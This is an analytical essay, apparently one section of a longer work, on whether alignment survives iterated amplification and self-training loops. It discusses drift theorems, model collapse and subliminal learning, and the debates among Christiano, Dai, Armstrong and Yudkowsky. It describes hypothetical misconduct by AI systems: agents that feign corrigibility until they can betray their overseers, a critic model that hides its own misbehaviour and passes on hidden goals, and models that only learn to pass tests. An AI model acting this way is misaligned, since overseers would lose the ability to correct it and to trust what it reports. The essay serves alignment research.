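A simple majority vote doesn't work for most of the questions that interested Christiano, because they have many acceptable answers. Three copies might write three different good letters to the tenant. In his scheme, the copies talk, propose one action each, and then vote for every proposal they find acceptable. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. This helps only if aligned copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance. When a task takes many steps, the copies also have to agree on a shared plan, so that the others can carry on if one fails.

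The copies also need similar abilities, because a malicious copy much cleverer than the rest could argue for failures too subtle for them to notice.

Discussion leaves each copy less time for the task itself, so voting costs capability. Suppose that one round of amplification adds G units of capability and multiplies failures by k, while one round of voting costs c units and divides failures by m. The combination can improve both capability and reliability if

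G / log k > c / log m

Suppose amplification adds 10 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while each round of voting removes 4 units and makes failures a quarter as common. Offsetting the extra failures takes about 1.66 rounds of voting on average, which removes 6.6 units, so the process still gains capability. If each round removes 7 units, the loss is 11.6, which is more than amplification added. Christiano thought it quite plausible "but definitely not a sure thing" that the gain would exceed the loss. He also warned that without working reliability amplification, cascading failures could be fatal to the plan.

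Some current pipelines do use voting. Huang and colleagues' majority vote removes reasoning errors that differ from one sample to the next. It doesn't correct drift, because the samples all come from the same weights, so any tendency in those weights affects all of them. If eight letters in ten now promise too much, the majority in a vote of three will promise too much about nine times in ten, and voting will discard some of the letters that still show the earlier behaviour. Voting can keep a model close to its usual behaviour, but it doesn't protect against a change in that behaviour.

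### Inputs that mislead every copy

Some failures depend on the question. For example, a tenant's email might contain a passage, planted or accidental, that reliably makes the model stop cooperating with the officer. Three copies that read the same email will then all fail.

Christiano proposed security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs that lead the model astray. A group of copies of the model splits a large question into small pieces, so that no copy reads enough to be led astray. Each round should multiply the effort an attacker needs. In the list that accompanied *Prize for probable problems*, he included the possible failure of this idea among the obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach.

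Two of the three prizes went to arguments about splitting tasks among agents. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for pointing out that a group of limited agents passing messages can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker might therefore use the group to run a harmful procedure, even if no single member sees anything suspicious. Langlois added William Saunders's point that members who see only fragments may be worse at noticing the attack.

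The largest prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the discussion around it. Dai compared corrigibility to translation. A good translator knows a great deal that she can't put into words, and she can't use most of it if she sees single words instead of whole sentences. In Dai's view, being helpful also depends on this kind of knowledge, because it means working out what a particular person wants and balancing that person's request against their interests and their control over the outcome. An overseer who sees only small fragments would become too literal to do this. Showing the overseer larger pieces restores the knowledge but also exposes her to inputs that could corrupt her.

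Christiano replied that many of the resulting mistakes would be failures of competence. An assistant that hacks a bank because it misjudged what its user would tolerate has made a serious error, but it is still corrigible if it doesn't hide what it did or obstruct correction. He aimed to avoid incorrigible behaviour reliably, work out whether this creates a basin, and then reach enough competence to be inside it. He acknowledged that Dai's worry was relevant, mostly to the last step. He also agreed that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can be unaligned, so everyone in the process has to avoid innocent-looking questions that invite the wrong kind of search, such as "What is the fastest way to make toast?" when the answer might include getting the user out of the way.

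Current self-training loops mostly avoid Dai's problem, because the model reads whole requests and can use everything it knows about people. The tradeoff is that they have no security amplification.

### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questioned the idea of preserving alignment. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that an agent is usually aligned only in certain circumstances and at a certain level of power. For example, a spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can only filter, but nobody knows what it would do if it could also decide who may send messages.

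Armstrong accepted that a training step could keep A[n+1] aligned on the tasks A[n] works on, with the actions open to A[n]. But the proposal needs A[n+1] to be aligned on harder tasks and with more actions open to it, and the first claim is no evidence for the second. A commenter on a later post by Armstrong gave the example of an AI that doesn't care how much energy it uses and uses ten times as much after each round. Starting from one watt, it causes no trouble for several rounds, but after ten rounds it needs ten gigawatts.

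According to Armstrong, Christiano answered that an aligned agent must do more than behave well now. It must also judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to do the same for the next one. Armstrong agreed that the induction works with this definition, but he found it much less intuitive. He expected any such property to fail at some step, be too narrow to matter, or contain a full account of human values from the start, in which case the induction would add nothing.

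Wei Dai replied to Armstrong that Cotra's summary, which Armstrong had relied on, leaves out corrigibility. The models in the sequence are supposed to learn from the human, H, how to be helpful and keep people in control, which they can do before they know what people value. Dai added that this depends on H trying to be corrigible, and that corrigibility's tolerance for error might prove illusory.

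Armstrong's criticism is harder to answer when no human is in the loop. Self-training can extend a model from writing letters to managing rent accounts, while the judge that approves its new actions has been tested only on the old ones. He also described how a careless human could create a manipulator. If H runs many copies of A[n] on a question and stops as soon as one produces a plan she likes, distillation rewards whatever wins her approval fastest. After a few rounds the models may be very good at persuading her, even without conspiring, because a bias common to all the copies is enough. Self-rewarding training routinely does something very similar, except that the model itself is the one being persuaded.

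He concluded that the rounds take a random walk through possible minds, guided only by imperfect local checks. His argument does not support a conclusion that strong, because corrigibility, if it works, would correct the drift. Without corrigibility, a loop with a fixed rubric may drift even further than a random walk would, because the rubric's flaws push in the same direction every round.

### Yudkowsky's objections

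Yudkowsky also argued that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. In his view, if thousands of good people each perform a tiny part of a computation and nobody understands the rest, their goodness can't influence what the computation does. Christiano's early descriptions did involve people who worked for a single day without seeing the whole task.

Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular pressures in a system, such as a search for whatever scores highest. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can still carry out an unaligned search together. The disagreement was over whether people can break down hard thinking without such a search, and he hoped to settle it by experiment. The 2018 algorithm was a first test of breaking problems down, on problems where H's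 method was already known to be safe.

Another objection applies directly to models that train on their own judgements. Yudkowsky imagined a Go network whose moves get a little better the longer it runs. Somebody trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, runs that network for longer, and trains again. The network never gets outside information about who won. However often the cycle repeats, the result can't be better than the opinion the original network would have reached if it had run for ever. Yudkowsky argued that amplification therefore works only if the system being amplified would become very wise if it ran for ever.

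Christiano accepted this, and said that amplification does no better than letting a human think for an unlimited time. He didn't regard it as a strong objection, because he thought humans would eventually converge on good enough answers. This reply no longer works without the human, because confidence in human reflection is no reason to believe that a particular language model would converge on good values if it thought forever and graded its own thoughts. A program that checks the answers does provide an outside verdict, as the rules of Go do, but only on what it checks.

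They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky was interested in the proposal because an exact copy of a good person would have her properties and no others, which a reward can't guarantee. He argued that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. He feared that even slightly inexact imitation would lose the guarantee, and that a system able to imitate a person exactly would be so powerful that it would already be dangerous.

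Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He relied instead on an overseer that is smarter than the learner and can see into its reasoning, and on techniques for finding rare, catastrophic behaviour. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. None of the five current designs fully meets either requirement, though Christiano considered both essential to his proposal.

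Yudkowsky doubted that corrigibility would last as a model became more capable. He compared corrigibility to the belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). A brilliant mind could in principle hold this belief forever, he argued, but training is unlikely to produce one. Each improvement in the mind's reasoning would also make it more likely to reject the belief. Christiano expected corrigibility to be part of how the model reasons, not a single conclusion that better reasoning could overturn.

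Another participant suspected that the broad basin contains agents that only seem corrigible until they can safely betray their overseers. Christiano replied that such an agent was never in the basin, and that its betrayal would be a separate failure to look for by testing the model adversarially and inspecting its internals.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky was certain. Christiano put the chance that alignment is the kind of task that scales cleanly at more than one in three, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't. Christiano wrote that he didn't think anyone was claiming to be done with the alignment problem. Yudkowsky, despite his objections, recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

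### Whether the overseer is in a basin too

Wei Dai returned to the basin idea in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). A corrigible AI and its overseer together form a decision-making system, which starts with flawed values because the overseer's values are flawed. The AI will faithfully help her even if she gives too much weight to a current ideology, prefers advisers who agree with her, or makes an innocent mistake about which new technologies are safe to use on herself.

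Dai argued that a good outcome also requires a basin of attraction around the overseer's true values, so that person and machine together tend to improve. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly and gets them slightly wrong should also improve, and corrigibility loses the advantage Christiano claimed for it.

One reply held that the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others. A system that examines its own reasoning carefully may remove mistakes faster than it adds them, while a careless one drifts. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and counted about three people working full time on the relevant questions. Another commenter thought the real advantage of corrigibility was that it avoided locking in wrong preferences, whereas an AI that had learned human values might lock in its best guess. Dai disagreed, arguing that an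 overseer with bad habits of thought could lock in her own preferences through a corrigible AI, and that people could at least inspect what a value-learning AI had learned.

Self-training loops have a version of this problem, because developers' flaws affect the principles they write and the examples they choose, and the loop then repeats those choices. Removing the human overseer does have one advantage. An overseer who reads thousands of persuasive answers may slowly adopt their assumptions, while a written list of principles stays the same. But without an overseer, there is no one to notice when the list is wrong. If the housing association's written guidance treats every late payment as bad faith, an officer may revise it after meeting the tenant who had been ill, while the model will only find better ways to apply it.

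### When testing finds nothing more to fix

A more recent criticism is that people and AI can correct many faults together, but not the important ones. In December 2025, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compared the process to building a new type of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. Builders can fix every leak they find there, but the ship must then survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust, and success depends on understanding how the ocean differs from the lake.

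Developers test a model in a laboratory, where it has little power and has not thought much about its own goals. Some faults show up only later, after it has run many research projects and helped to redesign itself. Similarly, a person may never think about a desire that is out of reach, and discover it only when her circumstances change. She may also follow habits that please her teachers until she examines them and finds that she doesn't endorse them. When developers find a fault, the easiest remedy is to train the model against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but they can't tell whether its cause has gone or the model has only learned to pass the test.

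Unlike a ship, a corrigible AI might warn its developers about such faults. The writer answered that the AI is mostly in the same position as the developers, guessing about conditions that neither has met. One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle period in which the AI starts to notice a problem and reports it, since people who lose their religious faith often do so in stages. The writer conceded that there was no strict dilemma, but still expected that in most cases the change would be fast or confused enough to be hard to catch.

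The post estimates that the iterative path is almost certain to fail. The writer reached that estimate by imagining faults that would pass every test, and admits that this can overstate the danger because some of the imagined faults may be implausible. The underlying point, that repair works only on errors somebody can detect, is less speculative. In the earlier formula, r may therefore be large for visible errors and close to zero for the rest.

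Self-training weakens this process at what was already its weakest stage. It produces and fixes examples very quickly, but it doesn't add anyone who might notice an unfamiliar problem. If the grader penalises an overt sign of an unwanted tendency, many rounds can remove the sign but leave the tendency, and later graders will have less evidence of it.

Soon after Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum warned that failures of alignment in the original model could grow when developers fine-tune it on its own outputs. Researchers had long known that ordinary errors can grow in the same way when they train a classifier on its own predictions, a method that dates back to at least 1963. In the contributor's worst case, a model with hidden long-term goals also serves as the critic, so it could hide its own misbehaviour and pass its goals to the model it trains.

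The same post acknowledged that experiments had so far found feedback from models more helpful than harmful. It recommended keeping people at the centre of the process and described a compromise in which a model writes critiques but a person makes the final judgement. The compromise is slower and may be less accurate for some tasks. The contributor based the warning on an argument and on experience with classifiers, and had no measurements of how a language model's values change over repeated rounds.

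## What does the mathematics of training on one's own outputs predict?

How much a small error matters depends on what the next round does to it. In the earlier formula a round removed a fraction r of the error it inherited, but a round can also enlarge that error. To cover both cases, let λ = 1 − r be the fraction that a round passes on, and allow it to exceed 1. If δ is the new error in each round and d(t) is the distance between a model's values after t rounds and its original values, then

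d(t+1) = λ × d(t) + δ

This is a toy model, because nobody knows how to measure a model's values as a single number, and δ and λ would vary from round to round in a real pipeline. Starting from zero distance with δ = 0.01, the recursion gives these distances.

| λ | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

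More careful training lowers δ, but it does not stop the distance from growing when the loop amplifies it. With λ = 1.1 and δ ten times smaller, the distance still reaches 0.57 by about round 43.

After five rounds, though, the three cases look much alike. Self-rewarding training ran for three rounds, and most experiments on repeated training stop at five or fewer, so it is hard to tell from their results whether a loop levels off or runs away.

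The recursion also assumes that every error points the same way. If the errors point in random directions and λ = 1, they partly cancel, and the typical distance after 20 rounds is about 0.01 × √20, or 0.045, instead of 0.20. Christiano hoped that corrigibility would keep λ below 1, but the data, the judge and the learning procedure also affect λ.

### Text that loses its rare parts

The best-known result is model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own samples loses the rare parts of what it first learned. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

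This happens even when the model is only a bell curve. If you draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat with the new curve, each curve has on average 99% of the previous one's variance. After 100 rounds, the variance is on average 0.99^100, or 37%, of what it was. At that width, a value that used to turn up about once in 370 draws turns up about once in 1.4 million. Rare values become rarer without any judge rejecting them, because small samples usually miss them and each new curve is fitted only to the latest sample. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on the previous round's outputs, by the ninth round it responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

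Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the outcome depends on whether developers throw the old data away. They proved this for linear regression, where one can calculate the error exactly. Let E be the expected error after training on the original data. If each round replaces the data with fresh output from the latest model, the error after t rounds is t × E. If each round adds its output to everything collected so far, the error is at most

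E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65E. After 20 rounds the two policies give 20E and 1.6E. Their experiments with language models pointed the same way. The guarantee needs a training set that grows every round, however. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues later found that training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data produces a slow decline. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved a related result, that repeated retraining stays stable if the first model is good enough and enough real data remains in the mix.

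These theorems concern how well a model reproduces a body of text. They bear on values mainly when a value shows up in unusual situations. For example, if one tenant in several thousand mentions violence at home, the right letter to her is quite unlike the others, and a training set drawn from the model's own output will often lack letters like it.

### How fast quality falls

The theory predicts a gradual decline, but in some experiments models began repeating phrases within a few rounds. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced rapid declines of this kind to the sampling software. Text-generation software picks each word using random draws, and a fixed "seed" makes those draws reproducible. In vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every text the same draws, and reusing that seed repeats them in the next round. A phrase that the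 draws happen to favour therefore appears in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes the phrase more likely, and the same draws then favour it again.

In each round, their models wrote 2,100 texts that passed a quality filter, and they trained a fresh copy of the original weights on those texts. They measured diversity as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds when one seed was used throughout. With a new seed each round, shared by all texts, it ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for every text it stayed above 0.99. In the toy model's terms, reusing the seed makes the errors point the same way instead of in random directions. Liu and Han also found the pattern in a published pipeline, where three quarters of the texts in one round of released data occurred 54 to 60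 times each.

Separate seeds did not stop all decline. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and their text became between a third and two times harder for an outside model to predict. The other three became incoherent. By the third round, 93% of samples from one of these, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of brackets and punctuation, yet the model scored almost perfectly on diversity because no two strings of nonsense matched. Liu and Han also trained StableLM-2-1.6B with weights carried over between rounds instead of restarting from the base model. Text quality was about the same either way through five rounds, which is some evidence that restarting alone gives little protection when the change is passed on through the data.

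A loss of quality after several rounds of self-training might come from the extra training itself rather than from the model having written the text. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, controlled for this by comparing each self-trained model with a control model trained for just as long on fresh real text. After five rounds, the self-trained model's perplexity on real text that neither model had trained on was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B, which has over ten times as many parameters. Each figure comes from a single training run.

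Gupte and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. An autoencoder fitted to the original model described each later round's model less accurately, especially in Gemma's later layers. Refitting it restored most of the lost accuracy, but in Pythia information about a given concept remained spread over more features than before. Hubinger wanted an inspection each time the teacher changed, and these results suggest that the inspection tools would also need refitting each time.

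A third, longer experiment, reported in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026), trained eight small models on a shared pool of one another's writing. When all eight contributed equally, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 per thousand words to 78 in five rounds. On the paper's scale of distance from the starting text, the group had moved 83 units by round five and only 15 more by round ten. If the toy recursion applied, λ would be roughly 0.7, though many other curves would fit two points. In a group where one model wrote half the pool, replacing half of all the text with fresh human writing slowed the change, leaving the models about 1.7 rounds behind after five rounds, on much the same path.

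So a loop can slow down and perhaps settle far from its starting point, and here it was settling on prose that had lost most of its articles and pronouns. All three experiments measured text or internal representations, not what the models valued.

### What repeated copying converges on

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a result about the long-run outcome of iterated learning, in which each learner sees examples produced by its predecessor, infers the rule behind them, and produces examples for its successor. All learners start with the same prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rule, and update it by Bayes' theorem when they see the examples.

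If each learner adopts a rule with the probability that it assigns to the rule after seeing the examples, then the chain forgets where it started. The chance that a distant learner holds a given rule equals that rule's prior probability. The reason takes one line. If the rule h already follows the prior P(h), and x stands for the examples, then the next learner's rule h′ has the distribution

Σ P(h) × P(x|h) × P(h′|x) = Σ P(x) × P(h′|x) = P(h′)

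where the left-hand sum runs over h and x and the middle one over x. Passing the examples on leaves the distribution unchanged, and as long as every rule can eventually lead to every other, all chains end up there.

Suppose there are two policies for writing to tenants in arrears. A strict writer promises too much in 10% of letters, and a generous one in 80%. Each learner starts with a 70% prior that its teacher is generous, and sees one letter. If the first writer is strict, the chance that each successive learner is strict is 60%, 43%, 35% and 32%, approaching 30%. If each learner sees more letters, the decline is slower but ends at the same value. The gap from 30% shrinks by a factor of 0.43 each round, so an error of the kind that λ describes would fade quickly. The original policy fades just as quickly, because the chain converges to the prior whatever the first writer's policy.

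A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is whatever its starting weights and training method make easy to learn. If every round restarts from a base model, the theorem suggests that habits added by post-training will weaken unless the examples are numerous and clear enough to identify them. This is a loose inference, since fine-tuning is not Bayesian sampling. Yi Ren and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to language models that learn from one another's output and reported experiments that supported its main prediction, that small biases grow over rounds. The theorem also applies to values, because a "rule" can be a policy towards people as well as a grammar. However, it leaves out selection, which nearly every pipeline that developers use includes.

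### What a judge adds

Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 what selection does. They were thinking of image generators whose users pick a favourite from several pictures, which the company may then use to train the next version. They assumed that a picture x with score r(x) wins in proportion to e^r(x), that the next model reproduces the winners exactly, and that the scores never change. With many candidates per choice, the model's distribution p changes as follows:

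p(t+1)(x) ∝ p(t)(x) × e^r(x)

The average score rises every round and the differences in score disappear, until the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the first version could produce. Repeated choosing has the same effect as optimising r, even if nobody writes r down as an objective. Ferbach and colleagues also showed that mixing in real data each round keeps the model from reaching this extreme.

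If the score is the model's own log-probability for an answer, as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the result is different. Taking r(x) = β × log p(t)(x) gives

p(t+1)(x) ∝ p(t)(x)^(1+β)

which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls sharpening. The following figures are invented. They show the share of drafts that promise a tenant too much, first with a fixed judge that slightly prefers such drafts (a score advantage of 0.2) and then with sharpening at β = 0.1.

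| Selection | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| Fixed judge | 60% | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| Sharpening | 10% | 3% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| Sharpening | 60% | 66% | 74% | 94% |

The values in both rows for the fixed judge rise because the judge gives the same push every round. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a share to the remainder, each round adds 0.2 and removes nothing, as in the toy model with λ = 1. Sharpening instead multiplies the existing log-odds by 1.1, so whatever most drafts already do, good or bad, takes over.

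Sharpening would therefore remove a habit that appears in a minority of drafts, whether the habit is good or bad. If 40% of drafts to a particular tenant explain plainly what happens if she doesn't pay, that explanation gradually disappears as the loop repeats. The number of drafts needed depends on how often the starting model already gives the answer it rates highest. If that is one draft in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

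Neither result covers a loop in which the model judges its own outputs and its judgments change as it trains. The grader in self-rewarding training seems to lie between the two cases, because its written rubric stays the same but each round changes the weights of the model that applies it. The doubling of answer length in that experiment looks more like the result of a constant push toward longer answers than of sharpening.

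These are the formal results on self-training most relevant to values, because the scores can reward honesty, flattery or anything else a judge can detect in an answer. The equations apply whether training makes a model better or worse, and if the judge rewards what people want, the same process steadily improves the model.

### When only the final answer counts

Verifiable rewards ignore the reasoning that leads to an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved how far the reasoning can move as a result. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward.) They measure language drift by how much the model π differs from human language, averaging over prompts x:

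LD(π) = average over x of KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large here when the model gives very little probability to things that people would write.

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under verifiable rewards. They consider a model that always gives the most likely correct answer after the reasoning a human would be least likely to write. As they mix this model with the original in increasing proportions, the expected reward never falls and the drift grows beyond any bound. The proof shows that such a path exists, but not whether training would take it.

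Supervised fine-tuning does limit how far a model can move from human language. The model imitates text from a fixed source, and that source is a fixed distance from human language. If the model never moves further from the source, its distance from human language is limited too.

That second theorem assumes that the source stays the same, but a self-training loop that fine-tunes on new output changes the source every round. Each source has its own limit, and the proof doesn't rule out the limits rising from one round to the next. STaR, for example, uses supervised fine-tuning, but the theorem applies to only one round at a time.

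Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits reward. This result comes partly from their choice of measure. People sometimes get answers wrong, so a model that never does gives zero probability to something people write, which makes the divergence infinite even if the model's reasoning is easy to read. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that correct answers after human-like but mistaken reasoning would mean that the words in the reasoning had changed their meaning. They have not tested the theorem experimentally.

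They tested whether drift occurs in practice on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Other models read part of each chain of reasoning and tried to guess its final answer. Llama and Gemma solved only 8% and 3% of the problems before training, and their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Copies of the same model from separate reinforcement-learning runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation.

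Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and most of its gain came from learning to stop after it had answered. Its reasoning stayed as readable as under supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when it discovers new behaviour, but tends to stay the same when training only brings out abilities it already has.

A model's values and the readability of its chain of thought could change independently. OpenAI's monitors, like many others, depend on reading the chain of thought, so a training loop that makes it harder to read weakens oversight even if the model's values stay the same.

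### Can an isolated loop stay safe?

Some recent work tries to prove limits on self-improving systems. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring alignment during recursive self-improvement, bounds the total drift over repeated cycles. It assumes that the drift in any one cycle is at most a constant times the size of the change in quality. It follows almost directly from this assumption that total drift grows at most in proportion to the number of cycles.

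*SAHOO* also claims that expected drift grows only with √C when the quality changes average out to zero. This doesn't follow, because the bound adds up the sizes of the changes, which don't cancel. If the changes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, their sizes average about 0.008 and add up to about 3.2 over 400 cycles. The claimed rate would suggest about 0.2.

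Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim, that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.) They represent the human safety standard as π*, the distribution of outputs that an ideally safe system would produce, and the agents' weights after t rounds as Θ(t). A system is isolated if its next state depends only on its current one. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then applies:

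I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

The left side is how much information the new weights contain about the safety standard, and it can't exceed the amount the old weights contained. The inequality is correct, but it allows the two sides to be equal, so a loop that lost no information would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit how the model behaves. A model can act against what people consider safe even when its weights contain that information, and its behavior can improve without any new information about the standard.

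The prediction therefore depends mostly on a further argument about rare behaviour. If a safe behaviour has probability P, a training set of N samples contains no example of it with probability (1 − P)^N. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 outputs is absent from a set of 2,100 about 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues then assume that a behaviour tends to become rarer when neither it nor anything similar appears in the training set. Under that assumption, the safe behaviour becomes rarer and the distance from π* grows.

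The argument depends heavily on the sample containing nothing similar to the case it missed. If a model trains on thousands of honest letters about ordinary arrears, those letters may also keep it honest in an unusual case that the sample missed. The formal conclusion is also weaker than the abstract's claim that the combination is impossible. It applies only once parts of the safe set have become this rare during training, and it describes what "typically" happens. The proof identifies a way that safety can decay, but how often real training loops meet its conditions is an empirical question.

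Much of Wang and colleagues' evidence from Moltbook can't test the theorem, which is about changes to a model's weights. In one case, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents joined and began drafting doctrine. These were conversations, and the account describes no retraining of the agents on what they had written. Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems built on the open model Qwen3-8B. One of them updates the model's weights, which is much closer to the process the theorem describes.

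In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat agents as programs and study the gate that decides whether to accept an update. They prove that if the candidates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate can always reach a correct decision about whether an update is an improvement.

For any proposed gate, the proof constructs a candidate that the gate misjudges. The current agent fails a simple task. The candidate first runs the gate on its own code, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time. Hiding the gate only makes such a candidate harder to find.

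This is a worst case, and Moser and colleagues don't claim that useful gates are impossible. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, and a gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement is safe but misses infinitely many real improvements. They show that if each test has a time limit and the number of candidates is finite, a program can reliably find improvements, as measured by the time-limited test.

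But reliability on a limited test doesn't prevent drift. In their example, an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but none within the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. Over five updates, the measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. All five updates meet the gate's standard, so it accepts them. This drift happens without any agent trying to deceive anyone or any program referring to itself.

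Both results apply to values as well as to ability, because the score in the theorems can measure either skill or good conduct, as long as it depends only on what the agent does. The housing officer's letters resemble the slow task, since whether a tenant can keep up the instalments becomes clear only months after a grader has scored the letter. The letters could therefore get worse in this respect round after round while their scores rise.

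Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, which would reveal the loss. Their impossibility theorem also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person's judgement isn't a program guaranteed to finish. They regard this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop, though it doesn't show that the person will decide well. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the system that proposes updates learned when the larger evaluations take place.

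## Does a single step preserve alignment in practice?

No theorem gives the size of δ, the error that one round adds in the toy recursion, but experiments can give some idea of it. In each round, Christiano's induction requires that training a model on an aligned system's answers produces an aligned model, and that an aligned model stays aligned when it gets more time or checks its own work. Researchers have tested each requirement, though seldom with iterated amplification in mind, so their experiments lack the amplified human who was supposed to oversee the training.

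### A preference that passes through lists of numbers

Suppose a developer gives a language model a system prompt (standing instructions) telling it that it loves cats, then asks it to continue the sequence "378, 232, 489, 550". The developer discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and trains a second copy of the model, which never sees the prompt, on the remaining lists. The second copy may then say "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

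Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mainly on the small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, to find out when it works. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, asked it 50 questions, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the answers that contained the animal's name.

They fine-tuned the student with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves each original weight matrix W0 alone and learns a small correction to it:

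W = W0 + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. The effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for dolphins did not transfer. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a low-rank correction, the effect disappeared. Their explanation is that, at some ranks, the student's easiest way to match the teacher's numbers also gives it the teacher's preference.

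The system prompt mattered even more. These are the shares of answers that mention wolves at rank 32:

| Student's prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The large effects appear only where the test prompt repeats the training prompt. The figures near 13% and 19% hardly depend on how the student was trained, so they probably reflect the test prompt itself. Nief and colleagues also recovered most of the effect by applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen".

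They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behaviour. The evidence is good for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains. The effect's dependence on matching prompts is also only partly reassuring, because a developer who trains and deploys a model under the same standard prompt always meets that condition.

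How exposed a self-training loop is depends on how far the teacher differs from the student. If the weights carry over and nobody selects among the outputs, the student begins as an exact copy of the teacher and has almost nothing to learn from it, whether directly or through unrelated data. A loop that restarts from a fixed model is more exposed, because whatever the teacher learned in earlier rounds could reach the student through data about something else. Self-distillation comes closest to the wolf experiment, since its teacher is the student with extra text in its prompt. All this is inference from the design. Nief and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and bands, in one generation of students.

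If it does apply, it weakens a safeguard in Christiano's scheme, which assumes that a person who understands the answers also understands what the model will learn from them. Nobody who reads "412, 533, 654" can detect a preference for wolves in it. The trace shows up only when two models are compared. Schrodi and colleagues located it at the few positions where teacher and student would predict different digits, and the effect vanished when they left those positions out of training.

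### Bad code and bad conduct

Cotra's narrow techniques stay close to what the overseer understands. A training set can also be narrow in the sense of covering one subject, but training on it can still have broad effects.

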